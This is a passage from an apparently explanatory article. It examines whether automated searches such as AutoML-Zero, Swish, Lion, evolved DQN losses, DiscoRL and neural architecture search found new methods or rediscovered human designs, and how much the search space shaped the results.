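The evolved rule differs from both because it uses the mean of the weights, which is a poor measure of their size. The weights 0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and 0 have a mean of 0.1, which gives a learning rate of about 0.1. If 0.2 becomes −0.2, the mean and the learning rate drop to zero, although the weights are as large as before. This difference might be useful for some unknown reason, or it might be an accident.

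Real and colleagues describe a kind of accident they call hyperparameter coupling. Evolution can set a program's learning rate with any expression that happens to have roughly the right value on the search tasks. In some programs, it used the length of a vector. These programs worked on small inputs, but their accuracy could drop sharply on larger ones until people replaced the expression with a constant.

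The only full program the paper prints for the ten-class task supports this explanation. All entries of the matrix start at zero, and the first training step sets them to about −0.21 because of a constant in Setup. The learning rate for the second step is therefore about 0.21. At that point, taking the mean only recovers a value fixed by that constant, though later updates change the mean.

Coupling alone does not explain why the rule appeared in 24 runs with ten classes and in none with two. Besides having more classes, the ten-class tasks had 45,000 training examples, compared with 8,000 in the standard two-class tasks, and their answers were vectors instead of single numbers. Any of these differences could have favoured a learning rate that changes during training.

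Given LARS and *Adafactor*, the rule is best classed as a variant. The counts come only from CIFAR-10 images reduced to 16 numbers each, so a test on larger inputs or other datasets could show whether the rule is useful.

### Where the searches started

The AutoML-Zero paper has "From Scratch" in its title, and its introduction describes evolution as finding neural networks from empty programs. According to the supplement, however, the run that found backpropagation began with random programs. This was necessary because Real and colleagues had fixed the number of lines in advance. The CIFAR-10 runs did begin with empty programs.

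| | Backpropagation run | CIFAR-10 runs | Task-change runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First programs | random | empty | evolved two-layer network |
| Ops in Predict and Learn | 3 and 8 | 58 each | 58 each |
| Program length | fixed | flexible, up to a limit | flexible, up to a limit |
| Correct answers | from random two-layer networks | photo labels | photo labels |
| Number of runs | 1 | 20 | 30 per task, plus controls |

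Starting from random programs gave little direct help, since almost none of them work. The other restrictions in the first column mattered far more. The teacher's formula takes three lines of code, and Predict had exactly three lines and only the three ops the formula needs. With the addresses available, there were about 720 million possible Predict functions, fewer than the billion possible cells in DARTS.

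The search had much more to find in Learn, whose nine lines and eight operations allow about 7 × 10²⁸ combinations, not counting different constants. Evolution had to put the operations in a working order, which random search could not do. But evolution was given only the parts of a two-layer network trained by backpropagation, and the data favored exactly that design.

One of the eight ops was the step function, which is the derivative of ReLU. Real and colleagues count it as school mathematics, but for a ReLU network it supplies the only part of backpropagation that would otherwise need calculus, since the rest is multiplication and addition. With the larger set of 58 ops, a program could get the same zeros and ones by dividing ReLU's output by its input (except when the input is zero), but Learn had no division in the backpropagation run.

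Real and colleagues wrote that teacher data and carefully chosen ops "bias the results in favor of known algorithms", and they designed the CIFAR-10 runs to remove both. This answers the concern about bias well for gradient descent on linear models, weight averaging and the other techniques in the best program, which evolved from empty code and a long list of general ops.

The evidence for rediscovery is weaker for backpropagation. The best CIFAR-10 program has only one weight matrix, so it has no second layer to pass error back through. In their blog post, Real and colleagues say the method rediscovered two-layer networks with backpropagation on small image problems, but the paper's example of such a program comes from the restricted run on teacher data.

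### What the CIFAR-10 format supplied and ruled out

Even the CIFAR-10 runs contained a good deal of human knowledge. The most helpful piece was probably the conversion of outputs into probabilities. The outer loop applies the sigmoid function, $y = 1/(1+e^{-o})$, before Learn runs. With the usual loss for two-class problems, the slope is then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial o} = y - y^*$$

so subtracting the prediction from the correct answer already gives the right direction for changing $o$. For a linear model, a program only has to multiply this difference by the input to obtain the exact gradient. A program with a bilinear form multiplies it by an outer product instead. Evolution did find these multiplications, but it never had to work out the derivative of a sigmoid.

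The division into Predict and Learn also favours methods that keep a small set of numbers and adjust them after each example. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores the training examples and compares new ones with them, would not fit in 14 vectors and three matrices. The limit on running time excluded slow methods.

Programs saw one example at a time, so they could not discover batch normalisation, which rescales signals using averages over a group of examples. Accumulating weights was probably so valuable because updates from single examples are noisy, and adding up many versions of the weights smooths out the noise.

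Real and colleagues also say that the space could not represent convolutions. These would have been useless on the proxy tasks anyway, because they rely on neighbouring pixels being related, and the random matrices that shrank the images had mixed all the pixels together. Deeper networks were possible but hard to find, because without loops or function calls evolution had to discover each layer separately.

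In their prize entry, Real and colleagues call the search space "fairly unbiased", but their paper says that an implicit bias remains and limits which algorithms the search can discover. It proposes adding loops, function calls and ways to handle several examples at once.

### What people did after the search

The search's best CIFAR-10 program had 26 lines of code. Automatically removing instructions that cannot affect the prediction reduced it to 17. Real and colleagues then picked out six sections that looked important and tested each by removing it and retuning the program. Four of the sections are the techniques described above. The other two had no significant effect, so the researchers deleted them. They also renamed variables, reordered lines and deleted a line that replaced the error with its sine.

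Moving the program to full-size images required a random search for new constants, which tried values from a thousandth to a thousand times each original and needed a few hundred attempts. The published program has three constants, including a learning rate of 0.0018. In place of that constant, the raw code multiplies the weights by their own standard deviation.

The researchers therefore seem to have replaced a value the program computed with one they could tune, which is their stated remedy for hyperparameter coupling. The line they replaced also closely resembles the learning rate taken from the mean weight. It evolved on two-class tasks, so evolution used statistics of the weights to set step sizes on those tasks as well as on ten-class ones.

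The 84.06% is therefore the score of an evolved program that people had edited and retuned. Real and colleagues also tuned the human designs, with the same budget. But the evolved programs required someone to work out which number was the learning rate, which is already known in a hand-designed network. Real and colleagues describe this analysis as time-consuming and suggest that future work could automate it.

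## Did searches for activation functions, optimisers and reinforcement learning rules find anything new?

Architecture searches mostly rearrange layers, but other searches have looked for the formulas inside the layers or the rules that train them. Between 2017 and 2023, researchers at Google found several short formulas this way, some of which people still use. All have close human precedents, and the most widely used is an exact rediscovery. The best candidate for a new mechanism is a reinforcement learning rule from 2025, but its novelty is hard to judge because it is stored in the weights of a neural network.

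### Swish

An activation function, such as ReLU, transforms each weighted sum in a layer before the next layer uses it. Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Searching for Activation Functions*, looked for a replacement for ReLU. Their building block takes two copies of the weighted sum $x$, passes each through one of 25 functions, such as $x^2$ or $\sin(x)$, and combines the results with one of 10 other functions, such as addition. A single block allows 25 × 25 × 10 = 6,250 formulas, few enough to try them all. Larger combinations of blocks allow around 10¹², so they searched these with a controller like Zoph and Le's. They scored each candidate by the accuracy of a small network trained with it on CIFAR-10.

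They chose this formula for further testing and named it Swish:

$$f(x) = x \cdot \sigma(\beta x), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The number $\beta$ can be fixed or learned during training. For the weighted sums 1.5 and −0.5 in the first section's tiny network, Swish with $\beta$ = 1 gives about 1.23 and −0.19, while ReLU gave 1.5 and 0. Swish resembles a smoothed ReLU, but for negative inputs it dips slightly below zero, then returns towards zero as they become more negative.

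With $\beta$ = 1, Swish is the same as the sigmoid-weighted linear unit (SiLU), which Stefan Elfwing, Eiji Uchibe and Kenji Doya had proposed for reinforcement learning earlier in 2017, as Ramachandran and colleagues acknowledge. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel had mentioned the same function in 2016, in their paper on another activation function, GELU. They also approximated GELU by $x \cdot \sigma(1.702x)$, which is Swish with $\beta$ fixed at 1.702. The search's contribution was therefore the learned $\beta$. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) divides the credit in much the same way.

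The formula was also easy to find. One of the 10 combining functions was $\sigma(x_1) \cdot x_2$, a gate like those in an LSTM, and setting both inputs to $x$ gives $x \cdot \sigma(x)$. At least three of the 6,250 formulas, or about one in 2,000, are equivalent to it, whereas the delta rule was far rarer in Chalmers's search space.

On ImageNet, Swish beat ReLU on all five networks tested. The table gives accuracy in per cent, using the median where there were three runs.

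| Network | ReLU | Swish, learned $\beta$ | Best human-designed alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 72.0 | 74.2 | 74.2 (PReLU) |
| Mobile NASNet | 73.6 | 74.9 | 74.7 (PReLU) |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 79.6 | 80.2 | 80.2 (softplus) |
| Inception-v3 | 78.4 | 78.7 | 78.7 (softplus) |
| Inception-v4 | 79.2 | 79.3 | 79.6 (softplus) |

Previously published functions could therefore provide most of the gain over ReLU. PReLU multiplies negative inputs by a learned number, and softplus computes $\log(1+e^x)$. Swish was more consistent than either. PReLU did worse than ReLU on Inception-v3, and softplus did much worse on translation, scoring 23.6 BLEU on one test set where ReLU scored 27.8 and Swish 27.6.

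The search also found less familiar functions, such as $\cos(x) - x$, which was less reliable. It beat ReLU by a point on one network trained on CIFAR-100 (similar to CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes) but lost by one to two points on two others.

Swish is still widely used. Tan and Le used it in EfficientNet, and it is part of SwiGLU, the gated unit in most well-known open language models. These models use $\beta$ = 1, the version researchers had published before the search. In Noam Shazeer's 2020 tests of gated units, a version with GELU did about as well as SwiGLU, so the gate seems to matter more than the choice between these two functions.

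### Optimisers before Lion

In *Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Irwan Bello, Barret Zoph and colleagues used a controller to build optimisers (rules for updating weights) from quantities such as the gradient $g$ and its running average $m$, known as momentum. Two of the results were

$$\text{PowerSign: } e^{\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\,\mathrm{sign}(m)} \cdot g \qquad\qquad \text{AddSign: } \big(1+\mathrm{sign}(g)\,\mathrm{sign}(m)\big) \cdot g$$

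PowerSign and AddSign both take larger steps when the newest gradient has the same sign as the average of recent ones. PowerSign multiplies the gradient by 2.7 if the signs agree and by 0.37 if they don't, while AddSign doubles it or sets it to zero. Both are variants of an idea Martin Riedmiller and Heinrich Braun published in 1993. Their method, Rprop, enlarges a weight's step while its gradient keeps the same sign and shrinks it when the sign flips. Neither PowerSign nor AddSign became a standard choice.

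In *Backprop Evolution* (2018), Maximilian Alber and colleagues searched for alternatives to backpropagation. They kept the network fixed and evolved the equation for the signal that each layer passes back to the one before. The ingredients included the layer's weights, its activations, and random matrices. One type of random matrix carried the signal from the output straight to an earlier layer, as in direct feedback alignment, which Arild Nøkland had published in 2016. Networks trained with some of the evolved equations learned faster than with backpropagation in short runs, but performed about the same after full training.

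### How Lion works

Lion is the best-known searched optimiser and a direct successor of AutoML-Zero. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, a team that included Esteban Real and Quoc Le, again evolved programs line by line. This time they supplied the gradient and searched only for the optimiser, using 45 mathematical functions. Every search started from AdamW, the standard human-designed optimiser, which updates a weight $w$ by

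$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}} + \lambda w\right)$$

Here $m$ is a running average of the gradient, $v$ is a running average of its square, and the term $\lambda w$ gradually shrinks the weights. Lion replaces the fraction with a sign:

$$c = \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\big(\mathrm{sign}(c) + \lambda w\big), \qquad m \leftarrow \beta_2 m + (1-\beta_2)\,g$$

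The usual constants are $\beta_1$ = 0.9 and $\beta_2$ = 0.99. Apart from the shrinking term, each step moves every weight up or down by exactly $\eta$. Lion needs less memory than AdamW because it stores only $m$, while AdamW stores both $m$ and $v$.

The closest human precedent is signSGD with momentum, which Jeremy Bernstein and colleagues published in 2018. It takes the sign of a single running average, so it is the special case of Lion with $\beta_1 = \beta_2$. Suppose $m$ is 0.05 and a large gradient of −0.6 arrives:

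| Rule | Value whose sign sets the step | New momentum |
|---|---|---|
| signSGD, constant 0.99 | 0.0435 | 0.0435 |
| signSGD, constant 0.9 | −0.015 | −0.015 |
| Lion | −0.015 | 0.0435 |

With a constant of 0.99, the surprising gradient doesn't change signSGD's update. With 0.9, it does, but signSGD loses much of its memory of earlier gradients. The gradient also changes Lion's update, but Lion keeps that memory.

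Giving the newest gradient extra weight is an old idea too. Nesterov momentum, based on Yurii Nesterov's work from 1983, averages the gradient into the updated momentum a second time. Taking the sign of the result gives exactly Lion with $\beta_1 = \beta_2^2$. With $\beta_2$ = 0.99, $\beta_1$ would be about 0.98, but the search arrived at 0.9. Lion therefore combines two known ideas and sets the two constants separately.

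The combination did improve results. Chen and colleagues trained a mid-sized Vision Transformer on ImageNet with several optimisers, tuning the learning rate and weight decay for the established ones:

| Optimiser | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Lion | 80.77% |
| NAdam (best human design tested) | 80.32% |
| AdamW | 80.12% |
| signSGD with momentum, 0.99 | 79.90% |
| signSGD with momentum, 0.9 | 79.54% |
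| PowerSign | 78.95% |
| AddSign | 78.50% |

The separate constants made sign-based training slightly better than AdamW, rather than slightly worse. Lion's lead over AdamW grew to 2 points without strong data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and shrank to 0.1 points on a ResNet. For language models with 1.1 to 7.5 billion weights, Chen and colleagues found no difference in perplexity between Lion and Adafactor.

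### How people simplified the evolved program

The search used the equivalent of one Google TPU chip running for about 3,000 days. Each run generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs, of which around nine in ten duplicated earlier ones. The best of 2 million programs from a random search still performed much worse than AdamW.

Chen and colleagues tested candidate programs on training tasks that took at most 20 minutes on one chip, while the real tasks could be over 10,000 times larger. Many programs improved on the small tasks while getting worse on larger ones. They therefore retested the most promising programs on tasks 10 and then 100 times as large, before choosing one partly for its simplicity.

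Software first removed the lines that could not affect the result. People then made further changes:

| Evolved code | What people did |
|---|---|
| limits the gradient, then takes its arcsine | deleted both steps, which didn't reduce quality |
| computes $m/\sqrt{m^2}$ in three lines | replaced them with $\mathrm{sign}(m)$, which is the same |
| stores the hyperbolic cosine of the update | deleted it, because the next step overwrites it |
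| averages twice, with constants 0.899 and 1.109 | replaced the two stored variables with one |

Lion is close to its starting point, AdamW. AdamW divides $m$ by the square root of an average of past squared gradients. The evolved program instead divides $m$ by $\sqrt{m^2}$, which gives the sign of $m$.

In the last simplification, Chen and colleagues rounded the two constants to 0.9 and 1.1 and multiplied them to get 0.99. The unrounded constants give 0.899 × 1.109 ≈ 0.997, so the evolved program averaged over roughly 330 recent gradients, compared with 100 for the published Lion. The published version clearly works, but one of the two constants that distinguish it from signSGD comes from human rounding.

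The search also found programs resembling two already published optimisers, AdaBelief and AdaGrad. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a later search that again arrived at sign-based updates but kept some of Adam's adaptive terms. The paper calls this convergent evidence, but the search's designers knew about Lion, so the evidence is not fully independent.

### Lion, AdamW and Muon

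Google has used Lion to train the model that predicts clicks on its search ads. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) notes that the abrupt jumps in Lion's sign function can cause convergence problems in some models, and describes RLion, a human-designed refinement that uses a smooth arctangent instead.

In later comparisons on language models, Lion performed about as well as AdamW but worse than the best newer methods. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared eleven carefully tuned optimisers on models of up to 1.2 billion weights. Lion roughly matched AdamW, and the fastest optimisers, including Muon, all used the matrix structure of the weights. Muon's speed advantage over AdamW fell from about 1.4 times on the smallest models to 1.1 times on the largest. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that many methods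 beat AdamW in short runs, but AdamW narrowed the gap to some of the strongest in longer ones. AdEMAMix, another human design, performed best overall. Lion improved with larger batches (more training examples per update), as Chen and colleagues also found.

Keller Jordan and colleagues designed Muon in 2024. It treats the momentum of a whole layer as a matrix and approximately sets all its singular values to 1, so the update is equally strong in every direction the matrix acts on. For a matrix with a single entry, this is the sign function, which Lion applies to each number separately. Chen and colleagues wrote that their search space lacked the functions needed for advanced methods such as Shampoo, a matrix-based optimiser from 2018 closely related to Muon.

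In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in all 20 paired comparisons that used equal amounts of data. With equal training time, Muon still won on images, but AdamW won on language because Muon's calculations took up more than half the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese language models GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 were trained with Muon. The first serious challenger to AdamW for large language models was therefore designed by people, a year after Lion.

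### Temporal-difference learning and its variants

In reinforcement learning, an agent uses rewards to learn which actions to take. It often does this by estimating each action's value, which is the total reward that will follow it. Temporal-difference learning moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next situation, so the agent can learn before it knows the final outcome.

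DQN, a human-designed method from 2013, does this with a neural network. For an action with estimated value $Q$, it minimises

$$L = (Q - Y)^2, \qquad Y = r + \gamma \max_{a} Q'(a)$$

where $r$ is the reward, $Q'$ gives the estimated values of the possible next actions, and the discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. If $Q$ is 5, the reward is 1, the best next action has an estimated value of 6, and $\gamma$ is 0.9, then $Y$ is 6.4 and $Q$ should rise.

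Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, used regularised evolution to search for a formula for $L$. A run lasted about three days on 300 processors and tested around 20,000 formulas, each with up to 20 operations. Starting from random formulas and using two simple control tasks, the search found exactly the DQN loss above. With only one task, balancing a pole on a cart, it found the same formula without the discount.

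The search clearly rediscovered the DQN loss, but the loss is a small part of the method and takes only seven operations in this format. People had supplied the value network, the slowly updated copy that provides $Q'$, the discount, an operation for finding a list's maximum, and the exploration method. As in AutoML-Zero's restricted backpropagation run, the search had to assemble suitable parts that people had prepared.

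In other runs the search started from DQN and tried to improve it. The simpler of the two results that Co-Reyes and colleagues highlight is DQNReg:

$$L = (Q - Y)^2 + 0.1\,Q$$

They interpret the extra term as a way to keep DQN from overestimating values, and compare it with two human methods from 2020, conservative Q-learning and M-DQN. But there is a much simpler precedent. $Y$ stays fixed during each update, so the slope with respect to $Q$ is

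$$2(Q - Y) + 0.1 = 2\big(Q - (Y - 0.05)\big)$$

This is DQN's slope with 0.05 subtracted from $Y$, and since $Y$ contains the reward, DQNReg learns exactly as DQN would if every step were penalised by 0.05. Reinforcement learning researchers have long used such penalties. In 1993 Sven Koenig and Reid Simmons showed that penalising every step can make exploration much faster than rewarding only the goal.

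The step cost could explain two of the results. First, Co-Reyes and colleagues found that DQNReg's estimates stay well below the true values. With a discount of 0.99, a cost of 0.05 per step lowers the values in a long task by up to 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5. Second, DQNReg solved some grid puzzles where DQN earned no reward. These puzzles give a reward only at the end, so a step cost can help by making actions the agent has already tried look worse than untried ones.

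DQNReg scored higher than DQN on four Atari games, including Road Runner, where it scored 65,516 against DQN's 39,544. This is weak evidence of a general improvement, because the DQNReg scores came from its best point in training and the scores for the human-designed methods came from earlier papers. DQNReg is a rediscovery written in a different form, which one line of algebra can confirm because its formula is readable.

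### DiscoRL: a rule stored in a network

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020), a separate DeepMind project, replaced formulas with a neural network trained to act as the learning rule for other networks. It determined both what an agent should predict and how the agent should learn from those predictions. After training only on toy tasks, the rule could also train agents on Atari games, with non-trivial results.

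By the definitions used here, the rule learned in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* is largely a rediscovery, despite its unfamiliar form. According to the abstract, the method discovered "its own alternative to the concept of value functions". But the paper also reports that the predictions converged towards an encoding of a value function and that the rule updated them using later predictions, much like temporal-difference learning.

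Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) scaled the approach up in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, published in *Nature*. Their method, DiscoRL, works in a loop:

1. Many agents each play their own game. They output a policy (a probability for each action), ordinary value estimates and extra predictions with no predefined meaning.
2. A shared "meta-network" reads the agents' actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs targets for the policy and the predictions.
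3. Gradient descent moves each agent's outputs towards its targets.
4. The program calculates how a small change to the meta-network would have affected the agents' rewards, and adjusts the meta-network accordingly.

The meta-network starts with random weights, so its targets are useless at first. Once it is trained, researchers freeze it and use it to train new agents from scratch. People supplied gradient descent, the ordinary value estimates and the idea of moving outputs towards targets.

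The first version, Disco57, learned from the 57 games of a standard Atari benchmark. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's notes on the paper, reports an Atari score of 13.86, higher than those of earlier hand-designed rules. The score averages the middle half of the results, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1.

But Disco57 had been trained on these games, so the Atari result mainly shows that the search succeeded at its assigned task. The tests on other games are better evidence of a general learning rule. Oh and colleagues report that Disco57 beat or rivalled the best existing methods on several benchmarks it had not been trained on. A second version, Disco103, added games from two of these benchmarks, ProcGen and DMLab-30, to its training and performed better. Both versions also worked on Crafter, NetHack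 and Sokoban, which neither had been trained on.

In November 2026, an independent researcher published a test of Disco103 on a much smaller scale. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, trained small networks for 4 million steps and gave them short lists of numbers instead of images. The table gives the average scores of five agents:

| Task | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −97 | **−82** |
| LunarLander | 94 | **188** |
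| Breakout | 1.6 | **9.2** |
| Space Invaders | 220 | **297** |
| Qbert | **874** | 409 |
| Seaquest | **441** | 389 |

DQN won four of the six tasks. This doesn't contradict the *Nature* results, which used large image-processing networks and up to 200 million steps, but it shows that Disco103 isn't better than older rules in every setting. Gaspard also trained a new rule on 16 artificial games generated by random neural networks, using about 616 GPU-hours. Agents trained with this rule beat those trained with the untrained version on all 26 games tested, but lost to DQN on all six tasks in the table. DiscoRL's approach therefore also works with modest compute, but hasn't yet produced a competitive rule that way.

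### What do DiscoRL's predictions mean?

The case that DiscoRL found something new rests on the predictions its designers left undefined. Oh and colleagues found that these predictions carry information about large rewards in the near future and about the policy's future entropy, which measures how undecided the agent will be between its actions. The agent's policy and ordinary value estimates contained less of this information, which suggests that the predictions are more than another form of the value estimates the designers had already supplied.

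An ordinary value estimate adds up all expected rewards, so it cannot distinguish one large reward soon from many small ones, and it doesn't include entropy. The finding is therefore good evidence that the predictions are more than a copy of the value function, but it doesn't show that the information is of a new kind, because earlier human-designed methods used similar information. In 2016 Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents to predict upcoming rewards as an extra task, and soft actor-critic, from 2018, includes future entropy in its values.

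The way DiscoRL uses these predictions may still be new, which makes it the best candidate for a new mechanism among the searches covered here. But nobody has yet described the mechanism precisely enough to compare it with earlier methods, so calling it new now would mean only that people have not recognised it as one of them.

The meaning of the predictions may also depend on the setting. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, compared Disco103 with other methods in more than 1,800 experiments on learning in teams. There, the undefined predictions drifted close to maximum entropy, so they carried very little information. They still helped by keeping the policy from collapsing into one behaviour too early, which an account based on Atari would have missed.

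### Formulas and network weights

Novelty is much harder to recognise in a network's weights than in a formula. Algebra can show that Swish with $\beta$ = 1 is SiLU, that Lion with equal constants is signSGD with momentum, and that DQNReg is DQN with a step cost. People can also delete parts of a formula to see what each contributes, as Chen and colleagues did with Lion.

When a learned rule is a neural network, researchers have to rely on experiments to tell whether it is new. They can test whether the network's outputs contain a known quantity, such as the value of an action. A positive result can establish a rediscovery, but a negative result rules out only the quantities they tested. Researchers may therefore mistake a rule they don't understand for a new one.

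Networks can represent rules that no one would think to build from a list of operations, and this flexibility may explain part of DiscoRL's success. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares such learned rules with readable ones that language models propose as code.

Researchers can sometimes turn a rule learned by a neural network into a written formula. In 2022, a team trained a network to supply one component of a policy-learning method, studied the function it had learned and wrote a short formula based on it. Both the network and the formula achieved state-of-the-art results on simulated robots. The component was small enough to study in full, and people had already designed the rest of the algorithm. DiscoRL's meta-network is much larger and controls most of the learning process, and no one has yet published a formula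 that reproduces it.

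## How far does the search space decide what is found?

Most architecture searches use narrow spaces, where networks drawn at random score almost as well as searched ones, so the scores depend mostly on how people defined the space. The search method matters much more in wider spaces, where most designs fail. But the few wide searches researchers have tried also returned mostly combinations of known parts, so narrow spaces are probably not the only reason for rediscovery.

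### Random designs as a baseline

The quality of a searched network depends on the search space, the search method and how the final network is trained. To help separate these effects, Lindauer and Hutter (2019), in *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*, recommend comparing the method with two baselines. Random sampling draws one design and returns it untested, so its expected score is the average of the whole space. Random search draws many designs, scores them and returns the best. If a sophisticated method hardly beats random search, the quality of its networks comes mainly from the space and the training.

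Early papers compared their search methods with very few random designs. Pham and colleagues tested one against ENAS, and Liu and colleagues tested 24 against DARTS. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, gave random search about as much computing time as DARTS, in the same search space. They used early stopping to save time. Every random design trained for one epoch, the best quarter trained for four times as long, and so on up to 300 epochs. This covered more than 700 designs on CIFAR-10 in nine GPU-days. They also tried random search with shared weights, which is roughly ENAS without the controller.

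| Method | CIFAR-10 error, average | CIFAR-10 error, best run | Penn Treebank perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search, early stopping | 3.03% | 2.85% | 56.4 |
| Random search, shared weights | 2.85% | 2.71% | 55.5 |
| ENAS, as published | not given | 2.89% | 56.3 |
| DARTS, as published | 2.76% | not given | 55.7 |
| DARTS, repeated by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78% | 2.62% | 55.9 |

Random search with early stopping did about as well as ENAS. Its error of 2.85% was the best of ten training runs of one design, so its small lead over ENAS's 2.89% means little. DARTS did better than random search, with an average error about a quarter of a percentage point lower. In the original DARTS paper, a random search of 24 designs had led to an error of 3.29%, so testing more random designs closed about half the gap between random search and DARTS.

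Random search with shared weights came closer still, but its results varied. Six complete runs on CIFAR-10 had an average error of 2.92%, and a second run on Penn Treebank gave a perplexity of 56.5, compared with 55.5 for the first. Human designs also remained competitive on language modeling. An ordinary LSTM with well-tuned training settings reached a perplexity of 56.3, the same as ENAS, and one with a richer output layer reached 54.4, better than any searched network in the comparison.

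### Training tricks, fixed layouts and random wiring

In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) compared eight search methods with random sampling on five image datasets. For each method, they took eight networks it had found and eight random ones from the same search space, and trained them all the same way. In 13 of the 40 comparisons, the searched networks were worse on average than the random ones. On CIFAR-10, the largest gain from searching was 0.69 percentage points.

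Training made a bigger difference. Yang and colleagues took eight random designs from the DARTS space and trained them with and without a set of published tricks, such as cutout, longer training and more filters. The tricks added over 3 percentage points of accuracy. With all of them, the best random design reached 98.15%, only 0.25 points below the record at the time.

Researchers fully trained 214 random designs from the DARTS space. Their accuracy ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, with an average of 97.03%. When the researchers replaced the list of operations with a deliberately clumsy one, which included plain convolutions as large as 11 × 11, average accuracy fell by only 0.18 points. Both versions used the same fixed layout of stacked cells, so the layout seems to matter more than the operations.

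Differences this small are hard to measure. Accuracy differed by 0.13 points on average between two training runs of the same design. Retraining a pair of designs produced the same ranking only 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Training tricks may matter less on larger datasets. *NASTransfer* (2020) confirmed their importance on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet a DARTS network scored 72.0% with plain training and 69.1% with the tricks. A network from another search method, NAO, scored 63.6% on ImageNet with plain training, so the choice of search made a larger difference than the tricks did. These results don't show that either search beat random designs.

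In *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition*, Xie, Kirillov and colleagues (2019) wired networks using random graphs generated by three classical methods from graph theory. They put the same type of convolution at every node and stacked the graphs in stages. Three networks from the best method scored 79.0% to 79.1% on ImageNet, while ResNet-50, a human design that needs about as much computation, scored 77.1%. Some of this lead may come from the separable convolutions at the nodes, which ResNet-50 doesn't use.

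Networks generated by the same random graph method had similar scores, but scores differed clearly between methods. Xie and colleagues concluded that random wiring still contains human assumptions, because people choose the rules that generate it. The NASNet search space also has such rules. For example, each node in a cell must have exactly two inputs. According to Xie and colleagues, architecture search has moved human effort from designing networks to designing network generators.

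### A space where random search falls short

NAS-Bench-101 is a space of 423,624 cell designs, each trained three times on CIFAR-10. Researchers can simulate a search by looking up the scores, then compare the result with the best design in the space. Wen, Liu and colleagues did this in *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), with searches that could each train 2,000 designs.

| Method | Average test accuracy |
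|---|---|
| Random search | 93.66% |
| Regularised evolution | 93.97% |
| Picking the best validation score in the whole space | 94.18% |

One design in the space has a test accuracy of 94.32%, but a search can't identify it from validation scores, so the realistic ceiling is 94.18%. Evolution closed about 60% of the gap between random search and that ceiling. Wen and colleagues did better with a neural network that predicts a design's accuracy from its structure. They trained it on 172 random designs, used its predictions to choose which others to train, and needed about a twentieth as many designs as evolution to reach the same test accuracy.

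The search method clearly matters in this space, but the gap is only half a percentage point. White and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a random search of $k$ designs will on average find one in the top $100/k$ per cent. With 2,000 designs, that is the top 0.05 per cent, or roughly the 200th best design in NAS-Bench-101. This is good enough when many designs are nearly as good as the best, which is common in heavily engineered spaces.

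Random search can still be competitive in newer work. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) used a language model to write a separate search space for each task. Within these spaces, random search did better than regularised evolution on three of six tasks and worse on the other three.

### What a space excludes

The argument that the search space decides the result combines three claims:

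- A search cannot return a design that its space excludes.
- Designers fill spaces with parts and layouts they know to be good, so the results resemble existing designs.
- Widening a space makes good designs rarer, so they take longer to find.

By definition, a search can't find a design that its space excludes. This explains why no search in the NASNet space could return the Vision Transformer, but not why the results look familiar, because a space that excludes attention can still contain a huge number of unpublished designs. Hardly any of the billion possible DARTS cells had been published before the search, so the winner was almost certain to be a new arrangement of known operations, and therefore a variant.

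In a study by Jeong and colleagues, a single missing option seems to have decided whether a search helped. The task, Darcy Flow, is to predict how a fluid moves through a porous material. Three language models each proposed a network and a search space around it. In one space, every option for the network's most important layers combined their signals in the same way, and searching brought no improvement. Another space included a layer that handled each signal separately, and the network improved when the search selected this layer.

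Researchers can also let a program search for the ops themselves. *Rethinking Neural Operations for Diverse Tasks* (Roberts, Khodak and colleagues, 2021) defines a continuous family of ops that includes convolutions and many other named ops. A search in this family can return an op that nobody has named. But White and colleagues note that the search starts from an existing network, such as ResNet, and changes only its ops.

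### Familiar parts

Designers build search spaces from networks that already work. According to White and colleagues, NAS-Bench-101 was inspired by ResNet and Inception, and Elsken and colleagues trace the skip connections and repeated blocks in other spaces to hand-crafted networks. Designers also exclude what they expect to fail. *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) describes a space that ruled out obviously poor designs, such as networks that begin with a pooling layer.

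If the search space explains the quality of searched networks, random designs from the same space should be good too. The 214 random designs from the DARTS space are strong evidence that they are. All of them use human-designed operations in a human-designed layout, so they resemble earlier networks as much as the searched ones do.

The search space explains most of the resemblance between the discovered architectures and human designs, but the search also determines some details, such as the extra parallel branches in the cells that regularised evolution selected.

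### How rare good designs become

The cost of a wider space is easiest to compare in bits. If a share $p$ of the designs in a space are good, finding one takes

$$b = \log_2 \frac{1}{p}$$

bits of information, which is the number of yes-or-no answers needed to single out a good design. Each extra bit doubles the average number of random draws.
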